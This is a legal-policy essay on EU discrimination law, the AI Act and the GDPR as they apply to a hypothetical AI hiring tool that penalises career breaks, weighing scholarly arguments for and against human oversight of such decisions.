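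The distinction between bias and discrimination is sound but easy to overstate. The Act's rules on outputs cover more than feedback loops. Article 9 requires providers to identify risks to fundamental rights and to test the whole system, and Article 82 allows an authority to demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers those rights. However, the Act has no test for deciding when a gap between groups is unlawful.

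### Whom EU equality law protects

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. Meding reads this list as closed, though "such as" suggests it is open. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Meding notes a debate about how far it also binds private parties, which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has partly settled. In *Egenberger* (2018), a case about a job applicant rejected by a church organisation, the court held that individuals can rely on Article 21 against a private employer over religious discrimination, in areas that EU law covers.

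Most claims rest on national laws that implement a set of equality directives. These directives cover different grounds in different areas of life:

| Ground | Work | Social security | General schooling | Goods and services | Main directives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2000/43/EC |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with exceptions | 2006/54/EC, 2004/113/EC, 79/7/EEC |
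| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No, for state schemes | No | No | 2000/78/EC |

These gaps hardly matter for the trainee scheme, because the directives cover all the grounds at work, but they matter for other high-risk systems. For example, the directives apply if an AI system that marks school exams disadvantages pupils of one ethnic origin, but not if it disadvantages disabled pupils, although national law may protect them. A 2008 Commission proposal to fill most of these gaps had still not become law in 2025. New consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026, extend protection to all the Charter's grounds for people who apply for a consumer loan.

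The uneven coverage of EU discrimination law also affects the AI Act. Article 10(2)(f) refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits, so that part of the provision covers only what the directives and similar laws prohibit. The provision also mentions harm to fundamental rights, which probably covers the disabled pupils whom the directives leave out, because the Charter lists disability as a prohibited ground of discrimination.

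### Direct discrimination and proxies

Direct discrimination does not require intent, so it does not matter that a model has none. A claimant can compare her treatment with how the firm treated, or would have treated, someone in a comparable situation. An employer usually cannot justify direct discrimination, apart from narrow exceptions such as a genuine requirement of the job. However, the directive allows justification for direct discrimination based on age.

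Deman considers direct discrimination a poor fit for AI, since most systems use neutral data that correlate with a protected characteristic. This is often true, but some proxies are so close to the characteristic that courts treat the two as the same. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. If the trainee tool lowered scores for maternity leave, the firm would probably face a claim of direct discrimination. A penalty for all career breaks is more likely to raise a question of indirect discrimination.

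### Testing the ranking for indirect discrimination

Suppose 46 of the 100 women and 10 of the 100 men have a career break on their CV. The tool shortlists none of these 56 people and one in three of everyone else. It therefore shortlists 30 men and 18 women, the same shortlist as before.

A claimant would first identify a neutral criterion or practice, here the lower score for career breaks, which applies to men and women alike. An applicant who could not see how the tool scores candidates would probably point to the ranking as a whole instead.

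The next step is to show that this puts women at a particular disadvantage. Women's selection rate in the trainee scheme is 60% of men's. EU law has no fixed threshold, but in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), where 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a rule on length of service, the Court of Justice thought that the difference did not look large enough on its face. The women's rate there was 89% of the men's, so the trainee scheme's gap is much wider in relative terms.

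It is also based on only 200 people. If the tool selected 48 of them at random, a gap of at least 12 points in either direction would appear about one time in fifteen. The Court has told national judges to consider whether figures cover enough people and whether they reflect mere chance. Results from several hiring rounds would be much stronger evidence than results from one.

The firm would probably argue that the comparison should include only qualified applicants, among whom men and women had the same chance. But if its managers treated a career break as a sign that someone was unqualified, the disputed criterion would already have affected whom the firm counted as qualified.

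If the court accepted that there was a disadvantage, the firm could still try to justify it by showing that it had a legitimate aim and that its means were appropriate and necessary. Finding trainees who will do well is obviously a legitimate aim. It is doubtful that penalising career breaks is an appropriate way to find them, because the tool learned from past hiring decisions and nobody has shown that people with breaks perform worse. The penalty is also unnecessary if a skills test, or the same model without information on breaks, would find equally good trainees. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), the Court held that an employer could not justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would be more expensive.

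The case would be harder if the software company had trained the tool on fair performance ratings and career breaks still predicted slightly weaker results. The firm could then argue that the penalty made its choices more accurate, and a court would have to weigh a small gain in accuracy against the exclusion of 46 women.

The recruiter could reduce the disadvantage by reading the 56 low-ranked applications and inviting the strongest applicants. The firm might also cite the recruiter's review as proof that the ranking was only a starting point, but this would be weak evidence if the recruiter had opened only the top 48 applications.

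### Proving a case

A rejected applicant rarely knows any of these figures, so EU law splits the burden of proof. The applicant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The firm must then prove that it did not discriminate, for instance by showing that sex played no part in its decision or that it had a sufficient justification.

Deman argues that AI makes the first step very difficult. If nobody can understand how a model reached its score, the applicant cannot identify the criterion that disadvantaged them. The relevant data and code are usually confidential, and few applicants have the expertise and money to analyse them.

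Older case law improves an applicant's position somewhat. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice considered a pay system that employees could not understand. It held that if a woman showed that women earned less on average, across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. By analogy, an applicant might not need to explain an opaque ranking if she could show the gap it produced. But she would still need selection rates by sex, which no one but the firm is likely to have.

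The Court has not given applicants a right to that information. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a qualified software developer without an interview and refused to say whom it had hired. The Court held that she had no right to know, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts pointing to discrimination.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers most Annex III systems and applies when a deployer bases a decision on a system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For the trainee scheme, this might mean telling an applicant that she ranked 140th, that a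 career break lowered her score, and that the recruiter did not open her application.

Deman notes that the duty to explain a decision falls only on the deployer, although the provider knows far more about the model. The Act also does not specify how detailed the explanation must be. Because the explanation would cover only the decision about one applicant, it might well leave out the selection rates she needs for an indirect discrimination claim.

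Human involvement affects which right applies. The GDPR already gives people a right to information about the logic of fully automated decisions, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not otherwise provide the same right. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. A job applicant could use the same reasoning against a recruiter who nearly always follows the ranking. If the recruiter really weighs each application, Article 86 is more likely to apply.

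The start date of Article 86 is unclear in practice. The 2026 amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a firm could argue that it owes no explanation until December 2027.

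Equality bodies, the public institutions that promote equal treatment, can get more information than an individual can. Article 77 lets national bodies that enforce fundamental rights get information and documentation about Annex III systems where they need it for their work. Before the amendment, they could directly request documents held under the Act. Now they apply to the market surveillance authority, which must provide access without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer. According to the amendment's recitals, equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies for information directly.

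If the documents do not settle whether someone broke equality law, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. For the trainee tool, testers could submit pairs of applications that differed only in a career break and compare the scores. This could provide evidence that a single applicant cannot produce, if the authority has the staff to run the test. The test would show how the tool scores applications, but not how the recruiter uses those scores.

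### Who answers for an overseen decision

Under equality law, the employer is mainly liable, because it chose the selection method and the recruiter acted on its behalf. It matters little whether the discrimination began in the model, in the recruiter's judgement or in both. In *Dekker*, the employer considered the pregnant applicant the best candidate but turned her down because its insurer would not have covered her absence. The Court held that liability did not depend on fault, so blaming a software supplier would probably not help an employer either.

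Compensation may be modest. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court accepted a cap of three months' salary for an applicant who would not have got the job even without discrimination. Many of the 152 people left off the shortlist would be in that position. National law decides most of the details, including whether an applicant can also sue the recruiter personally.

Public authorities enforce the AI Act. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the Act gives the applicant no right to compensation. If the authority finds that the tool does not comply, it can order the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most. The software company is responsible for failures in design and data, and the firm for failures in use, such as assigning an untrained recruiter. However, under Article 25, the firm takes on the provider's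 obligations if it puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it, for example by retraining it in a way that the original assessment did not foresee.

The revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, offers rejected applicants very little help. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer, such as a software company, without proving fault if a defective product causes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. Its recitals state that discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. A woman who lost a traineeship because of a skewed score could not claim her lost wages under the directive. If the rejection caused a diagnosed depression, she might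 have a claim, but she would have to show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the illness.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. Deman reports that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The firm may be able to recover some of its losses from the software company under their contract, so it has good reason to negotiate terms on bias before it buys the tool.

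## The case that human oversight makes decisions fairer

The AI Act requires both human oversight and checks for bias, but it never explains how a person overseeing a system would make its decisions fairer. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue that a person can do so by correcting the system's bias, answering for its decisions, and bringing empathy and context to them. They present these as normative claims about what oversight is for. Whether people manage to do these things is an empirical question, and the researchers are fairly frank about the obstacles.

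### Correcting the tool's bias

Part of this argument rests on the text of the Act. Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights, and Corrêa and colleagues infer from this that oversight must also aim to reduce discrimination. They admit that this "may be a high expectation", but EU lawmakers chose to set it.

The practical part of the case assumes that the tool is sometimes biased, that the reviewer notices something the tool's data or design leaves out, and that the reviewer is able and willing to act on it. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of police who use AI to analyse airline passengers' booking records and public data. The system produces only probabilities, so officers review its analyses before deciding whether to investigate someone further. One stated reason for this review is that people can counterbalance the system's bias.

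Human oversight may make decisions fairer even when reviewers are prejudiced, as long as their mistakes differ from the tool's. A recruiter with ordinary prejudices might still find it odd that a tool ranks nearly everyone with a career break at the bottom, and read those applications properly. The argument is weakest when the reviewer and the tool share a bias, for instance because the tool was trained partly on the recruiter's own past decisions.

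Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that overseers may rely too much on the system, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. They still think the extra safeguard seems preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. That is reasonable as long as the review does not make anyone else less careful. For example, a software company might test its model less thoroughly because it expects recruiters to catch the errors.

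### Someone to hold responsible

Fairness can also mean accountability, where whoever makes a decision has to justify it and face the consequences if it was wrong. Corrêa and colleagues point out that legal liability exists to compensate victims and deter people from causing harm. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot pay compensation, and it is not deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. Oversight places a person or an organisation behind the system who can pay compensation and be deterred. In their example, a patient misdiagnosed by an AI system can hold someone accountable for the wrong treatment if a trained doctor had to review and confirm the diagnosis.

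This argument is weaker than it looks as a point about compensation, because the hypothetical firm is liable for discriminatory hiring whether or not a recruiter looks at the ranking. It is stronger as a point about reasons. A rejected applicant can ask the recruiter why she did not get an interview, and a court can press for a better answer. A recruiter who expects such questions has a motive to read carefully, if the recruiter actually controls the result.

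### Empathy and context

Corrêa and colleagues describe empathy as the ability to understand and react to other people's emotions and circumstances. They distinguish it from fairness, which involves treating people according to consistent standards. Empathy contributes to fairness by helping decision-makers understand facts they should take into account.

In one of their examples, an employee misses deadlines after a personal loss. A system that applies rigid performance metrics flags the employee as underperforming and triggers a penalty, but a manager who understands the situation can offer flexibility. In another, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks, learns that the student has a learning disability or cares for younger siblings, and arranges extra time or tutoring.

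For this to work, relevant facts must be missing from the data, and the human overseer must be able to discover and act on them. The first condition is easy to meet, since a CV rarely explains why someone left a job. The second is harder to meet in hiring. The manager and the teacher know the person they are judging and can talk to them, but a recruiter with 200 applications mostly has documents.

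Equality law already requires this kind of attention to disabled people. Article 5 of Directive 2000/78/EC obliges employers to take appropriate measures, "where needed in a particular case", to give a disabled person access to work, unless the burden would be disproportionate. An applicant whose tremor makes a timed typing test misleading may need a different test. No general rule can specify what each applicant will need, so somebody at the firm has to consider each one.

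### What a decision owes the individual

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Reuben Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. This is the notion that each case needs to be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them.

A model trained on past cases generalises by design. Suppose a hiring tool records only the length of career breaks, and two applicants each have a three-year break. One ran her town's food bank, and the other was recovering from an illness. The tool penalises both equally. A recruiter who reads their letters can consider what, if anything, each break reveals about the applicant. The software company could add a field for the reason, but eventually an applicant's circumstances will fit none of the options.

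Geddes argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that the growing use of predictive algorithms in judicial decisions is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. These algorithms derive their authority from patterns in populations, while the law has traditionally relied on careful evaluation of the individual.

People also make this complaint about rules that do not involve computers. When the United States introduced sentencing guidelines to limit judges' discretion, many judges objected that they could no longer adequately consider the particulars of a case. *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice*, a blog post by michaelgheller, quotes the response of the law professor Kate Stith and the federal judge José Cabranes: "the need is not for blindness, but for insight, for equity".

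This claim is about what people are owed when a decision affects them, so it could hold even if human review did not improve average accuracy. In the trainee scheme, the tool passes over 32 qualified applicants. Suppose the recruiter reads all 200 applications, draws up a new shortlist and also makes 32 mistakes. Accuracy is unchanged, but a person has considered every rejected applicant's case. Similarly, most people would think a defendant deserves a trial even if a statistical model could predict guilt as reliably as a jury.

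The claim has limits, since many applicants would presumably prefer the tool if the recruiter made 60 mistakes. The argument also fits hiring less well than criminal trials, because a court can acquit every innocent defendant, but if the firm has only 48 interview places, giving one applicant a place takes it from another. The recruiter can first judge each application on its own merits, but must eventually compare them.

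Newer AI systems cast doubt on the premise that only people can weigh unforeseen circumstances. A hiring tool built on a large language model can read a cover letter and consider a reason for a career break that no developer anticipated. A defender of individual justice can answer that applicants deserve to be judged by someone who can take responsibility for the decision. The argument then rests on accountability and no longer depends on people reading letters better than machines do.

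### Article 22 of the GDPR

EU data protection law already contains a version of this entitlement. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The accompanying recital gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

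The article applies only to "solely" automated decisions. In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory group of data protection authorities, issued non-binding guidelines on how much human involvement takes a decision outside the article. As Corrêa and colleagues report, the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision", and the review must be more than a "token gesture". The guidelines add that a decision still counts as automated if someone routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result. So if a recruiter may change a ranking but never does, the decision could still count as automated. Article 26 of the AI Act later required human overseers to have authority and competence too.

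In the guidelines' hiring example, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications may need fully automated sifting to produce a shortlist, and could then rely on the contract exception. The invented firm could hardly make that case with 200 applications.

The GDPR recital on Article 22 calls for sound statistical procedures and for technical and organisational measures to prevent discriminatory effects. It lists human intervention separately, next to the rights to express a view, receive an explanation and challenge the decision. Human intervention therefore seems to be meant mainly as a way for people to get a hearing, which is closer to individual justice than to correcting bias.

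### The passenger-records judgment

The best judicial support for human review as a check on bias comes from *Ligue des droits humains* (Case C-817/19), a 2022 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A human rights association had challenged Belgium's law implementing the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive. Under the directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit, whose software checks it against databases or preset criteria. If the software flags a passenger, staff must review the match before the unit passes it to authorities such as the police.

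The Court upheld the directive, but only on a restrictive reading that gave human review a central role:

- Staff must review each match individually, both to identify false positives and to exclude discriminatory results.
- The unit must not pass on a match if the review leaves no reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to believe that the processing led to discriminatory results.
- Member states must provide clear and precise rules to guide reviewers, and the unit must set objective review criteria, document its reviews and have the necessary staff and resources.
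- The authorities that receive a match must, where applicable, prefer the result of the human review to the automated result.

Reviewers in this system corrected errors. In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people the software flagged turned out to be false positives. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the system's suitability "depends essentially on the proper functioning of the verification" by people. However, the false-positive figure does not show how often reviewers noticed discrimination, which is harder to see in a single case than a mistaken identity.

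The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human intervention or review, mainly because the directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". It added that such technology could make individual review redundant, because it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. The ban does not cover hiring tools, and the AI Act expressly allows systems that keep learning. But the Court's concern about review also applies to hiring tools, because a recruiter who cannot find out why an applicant ranked 140th has little basis for reviewing the ranking.

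The judgment interprets the PNR Directive in the light of the Charter. It does not interpret Article 22 of the GDPR, set a minimum time for a review or specify what share of errors reviewers must catch. The individual review covers only the passengers whom the software flagged, because they are the ones an error could harm. In the trainee scheme, an error could harm the 152 applicants left off the shortlist, and a recruiter who opens only the top 48 applications would miss it.

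### The credit-scoring judgment

*To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) describes *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21) as the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. A woman known as OQ had failed to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but cited trade secrecy when she asked which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

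In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court found that producing a credit score meets all three conditions if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score from the credit agency SCHUFA led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted as a decision, OQ, the loan applicant, could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not have the information to give one. It also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it.

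In this judgment, the Court did not adopt the Working Party's test or define meaningful review. It did not need to, because the question it answered assumed that SCHUFA produced the scores automatically. Corrêa and colleagues overstate the judgment when they write that the Court emphasised that human involvement must be significant and capable of influencing the outcome, though this fairly describes the Working Party's test. The Court also did not specify how often a lender must follow a score to draw strongly on it.

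*SCHUFA* also involved two organisations, an agency that calculated the score and a lender that used it. If the hypothetical firm runs the ranking tool itself, it performs both steps, and part of the Court's reasoning about the gap in protection no longer applies. An applicant might then do better to argue that the recruiter's review was a formality and that the firm's own decision was fully automated.

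In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another case on automated credit checks, the Court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach a result from their data. Such an explanation helps people contest a decision, but the ruling did not settle what counts as genuine human review.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026. The proposal would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which might help the invented firm even though it has only 200 applications. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have had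 doubts too, because EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among them dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current Article 22 stays in force for now.

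### When empathy is partial

An objection to this is that people do not extend empathy evenly. They often sympathise more readily with people who resemble them. A recruiter who once took time off to raise children may forgive a similar break, but not one caused by addiction or a prison sentence. The managers who preferred men may have believed they were judging who would fit in. An applicant who writes movingly about a bereavement also has an advantage over one who keeps it private.

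Binns raises the related problem that people may apply human judgement unevenly and so create inequities in individual justice. If the recruiter has time to reread only 20 of the 152 rejected applications, the other 132 applicants are judged on their scores alone.

Corrêa and colleagues' distinction between empathy and fairness suggests a reply. Empathy can help the recruiter find out what happened, and the recruiter can then apply a consistent standard to decide how much it matters. A recruiter who disregards one applicant's career break because she was caring for a parent should do the same for everyone who took a break for that reason. The firm could ask all applicants about career breaks, so that the most eloquent do not benefit most, and could have the recruiter record a reason for each override, so that a colleague can compare similar cases. It could also choose the 20 applications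 at random. In the passenger-records case, the Court followed much the same logic when it required objective review criteria and documentation.

Decisions would still be partial without the recruiter, because the managers' old preferences would affect every applicant's score.

Whether human oversight makes hiring fairer depends heavily on the reasons that recruiters record. "She spent the break caring for a parent" is a much better reason than "She would fit in", which a colleague cannot check against other cases.

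However, each rule that makes recruiters more consistent leaves them less room to respond to something nobody foresaw, which is what the American judges disliked about sentencing guidelines. Binns sees reconciling individual justice, consistency and non-discrimination as a challenge for any system with a human in the loop. Requiring recruiters to give reasons, without dictating the result, probably involves the smallest trade-off between these aims.

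### Where the Act falls short

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly supports the three links. They begin with how it splits responsibility. The provider chooses most of the oversight measures but may know little about where and how customers will use the system. For instance, the software company might design a screen that always shows the score first, although the firm wants its recruiter to form an opinion before seeing it. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, so the company may eventually learn of the problem, but by then the tool will have ranked real applicants. Corrêa and colleagues want providers and deployers to work out oversight together before the system is first used, and providers to build interfaces that deployers can adjust.

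They also object that Article 14 concentrates on technical measures and does not explicitly mention organisational ones. This could put a disproportionate burden on individual overseers, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". The criticism is a little too strong, given the firm's own duties under Article 26. Corrêa and colleagues argue that because the firm is free to organise the work, it must define and test the overseer's tasks before assigning them. This duty would be valuable, but Article 26 does not expressly impose it.

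Another weakness is the Act's assumption that people oversee a system better when they can interpret its output. Corrêa and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often take an explanation as general evidence that a system is competent, without engaging with the explanation's content, and that explanations can increase trust even when the system is malfunctioning. If the screen shows a "three-year career break" as the reason for a low score, the recruiter may accept it when they should question it. Corrêa and colleagues recommend training overseers in the wider psychology of working with AI, beyond automation bias.

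Finally, Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for not guaranteeing overseers the time they need to look for discrimination and understand an applicant's circumstances. They accept that a law covering so many kinds of system could not set a number of minutes, but think it could have required enough time for each system. They suggest basing the amount on the state of the art in each field, and having deployers write protocols that specify when and for how long people should review outputs.

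The Commission's guidelines and the harmonised standards could include these remedies, and a firm could adopt most of them now if it were willing to pay for the extra reading time.

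## The case that human oversight fails and gives false assurance

Paying for extra reading time only makes sense if recruiters use it well, and sceptics doubt that they would. The best-known statement of this view is *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green compared 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use such tools. Green argues that people cannot do the oversight these policies assign to them, so requiring it makes flawed systems look acceptable without making them safer. Institutions should therefore have to justify a system before they use it, instead of relying on somebody to catch its mistakes.

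Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. This covers a recruiter reading a ranking, but not an audit of last year's shortlists. Much of the analysis also applies to private firms, because some of the 41 documents are not limited to government.

### Why people may be unable to do the job

Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. Green thinks none of these approaches works.

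Laws that restrict solely automated decisions are easy to avoid because, read literally, they don't apply if a human is even nominally involved. In the EU, the 2018 guidelines on Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* judgment have made this harder. Some of these laws also let people request human review after an automated decision, but by then the harm may be done, and many people don't know they can ask.

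Oversight can fail even when reviewers have real discretion, because they may use it badly. Green cites research in which people followed wrong recommendations and overrode right ones. This research includes cases of American judges treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Policies that demand meaningful human input generally require reviewers to have the authority to disagree, to understand the system and to avoid depending on it. Article 14 of the AI Act sets similar requirements. Green argues that many officials already have this authority and tend to use it badly, that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. An algorithm can also change how people weigh different considerations. In simulated court decisions, people who saw risk scores gave risk more weight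 relative to other considerations, apparently without noticing. A recruiter who sees how closely each applicant resembles past hires might likewise give more weight to conventional careers.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an underlying problem in 1983. An organisation automates a task because a machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to check the machine. Green concludes that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own.

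This applies less well to hiring than it seems to. The firm may have bought its tool because it was cheap, without knowing whether it predicts better than the recruiter. The recruiter may also have information the tool lacks, such as the reason for a career break, and can then correct one score without being better than the tool at ranking all 200 applicants.

### How a safeguard can lower standards

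If oversight does not work, requiring it may do harm by giving organisations a reason to adopt systems they would otherwise reject. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, so it required warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it is not allowed to change any.

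Human review also lets an organisation promote an algorithm as reliable while playing down its influence on decisions. Austria's public employment service said its algorithm for deciding how to help job seekers was objective and precise. When critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

A requirement for human review could lower standards even if the reviewer did some good. In the trainee scheme, the tool misses 12 of the 30 qualified women. Suppose the software company could halve this number by retraining the model, a recruiter who reads the rejected applications finds a third of the qualified women the tool missed, and the firm can add interview places. With both retraining and review, 4 qualified women miss out. With retraining alone, 6 do. If the company skips the retraining because it is counting on the recruiter, 8 do, which is fewer than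 the original 12 but two more than under a rule that required only retraining.

The effect of human review depends largely on whether it replaces other precautions or adds to them. Green shows that courts, agencies and vendors cite human review when they defend algorithms, but not how many of these systems they would have improved or abandoned without it.

The AI Act is less exposed to this problem than Article 22 of the GDPR, because its duties on data and risk apply whether or not anyone reviews the output. But the software company still judges how much remaining risk is acceptable, and it could overestimate how many errors recruiters will catch.

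### Making institutions justify the system first

Green does not want governments to remove the human and let algorithms run alone. The proposed alternative, "institutional oversight", has two stages.

An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the system was, and Green puts police facial recognition in this category. The AI Act has prohibitions of its own, such as a ban on most systems that infer emotions at work. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm, given what is at stake:

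| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, and use the algorithm only if research shows that it helps |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, and use the algorithm only if research shows that it helps | People decide alone |

Hiring trainees probably needs quite a lot of discretion, and a tool that learned from the managers' preference for men is not trustworthy, so under this scheme the recruiter would read the applications without it. If the software company retrained the tool on a better measure of ability and it passed rigorous tests, the firm could consider using it, but would still need evidence that recruiters choose better with it than without it. Green suggests running experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners before the system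 goes into use, and monitoring overrides for racial disparities afterwards.

The research on overrides supports the position in the top-left box, which is a surprising one for a critic of algorithms to take. If people usually make a good algorithm's decisions worse, they should interfere with it less.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology and must first publish a report on it. Private employers have no obvious equivalent of a body that could give this approval. German works councils come fairly close, because they must approve an employer's guidelines for selecting staff, but they represent employees and not rejected applicants.

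The AI Act already contains parts of this scheme, including checks before sale and, for some deployers, an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. It does not require public approval, and it does not expressly require evidence that overseers can do their job. Green would presume that oversight is ineffective until the organisation proposing it shows that it works.

However, a council with little time or expertise might rubber-stamp a vendor's report, just as a tired recruiter might rubber-stamp a ranking. Green acknowledges that good public participation is still an open problem, and does not show that institutional reviews catch bias more often than individual overseers do. Still, one clear advantage of these reviews for detecting bias is that they can examine results for a whole pool of applicants before the tool affects anyone.

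### When people and machines combine badly

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn in *Humans in the Loop* that combining a person and a machine can produce "the worst of both worlds". For example, human bias can undermine the algorithm's consistency, or the algorithm's speed can leave people unable to make informed decisions. Lawmakers often hope to combine a machine's consistency with a person's feel for context. The paper calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The lists cover the person and the machine separately, so they leave out how each changes the other's work.

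In the trainee scheme, the tool might penalise every career break, and the recruiter might override it only for applicants who seemed familiar. The firm would then lose the tool's consistency, and most applicants would still get no individual consideration.

Incentives can make human oversight fail, as an American system for controlling opioid prescriptions shows. Many states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing certain drugs. The company behind it says its score should not replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. This gives doctors a strong reason to follow the score even though they are free to overrule it. Recruiters who must justify their decisions only when they override an algorithm face a similar but weaker incentive.

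Crootof and colleagues also list nine roles that a human in the loop might play, including correcting errors and bias, giving reasons, protecting dignity, slowing the process down, taking responsibility and keeping a job. If lawmakers do not specify the role, nobody can tell whether the person is fulfilling it. Green's evidence on accuracy counts against the recruiter as a corrector of errors, but it does not settle whether applicants are owed a human hearing. A recruiter who approves rankings without reading them neither corrects errors nor gives applicants a hearing.

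In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof and colleagues use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. The draft mainly required deployers to follow the provider's instructions, and it made nobody responsible for the human and the machine as one system. Article 26 of the final Act partly addresses this by giving deployers duties of their own, but responsibility remains divided. Crootof and colleagues also asked how anyone would verify that an overseer protects fundamental rights when people disagree about what fairness means, and the final Act leaves this unresolved.

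### Blame and the nearest human

Sceptics argue that the human overseer may be the wrong person for applicants to hold responsible, though supporters see having someone to hold responsible as a benefit of oversight. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened, and this protects the technological system.

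One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off backup pumps that should have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room didn't directly show the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about a problem with a pipe but kept the reactor running. The firm could similarly blame the recruiter for missing a gap between selection rates for men and women that the screen never showed.

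Green describes a more recent case, in which Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green would reduce operators' share of the blame when nobody could reasonably have expected them to succeed, but would not give them complete immunity.

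The deployer stays legally responsible whatever the recruiter did, which is a good answer to the worry that the firm could avoid paying compensation by blaming its employee.

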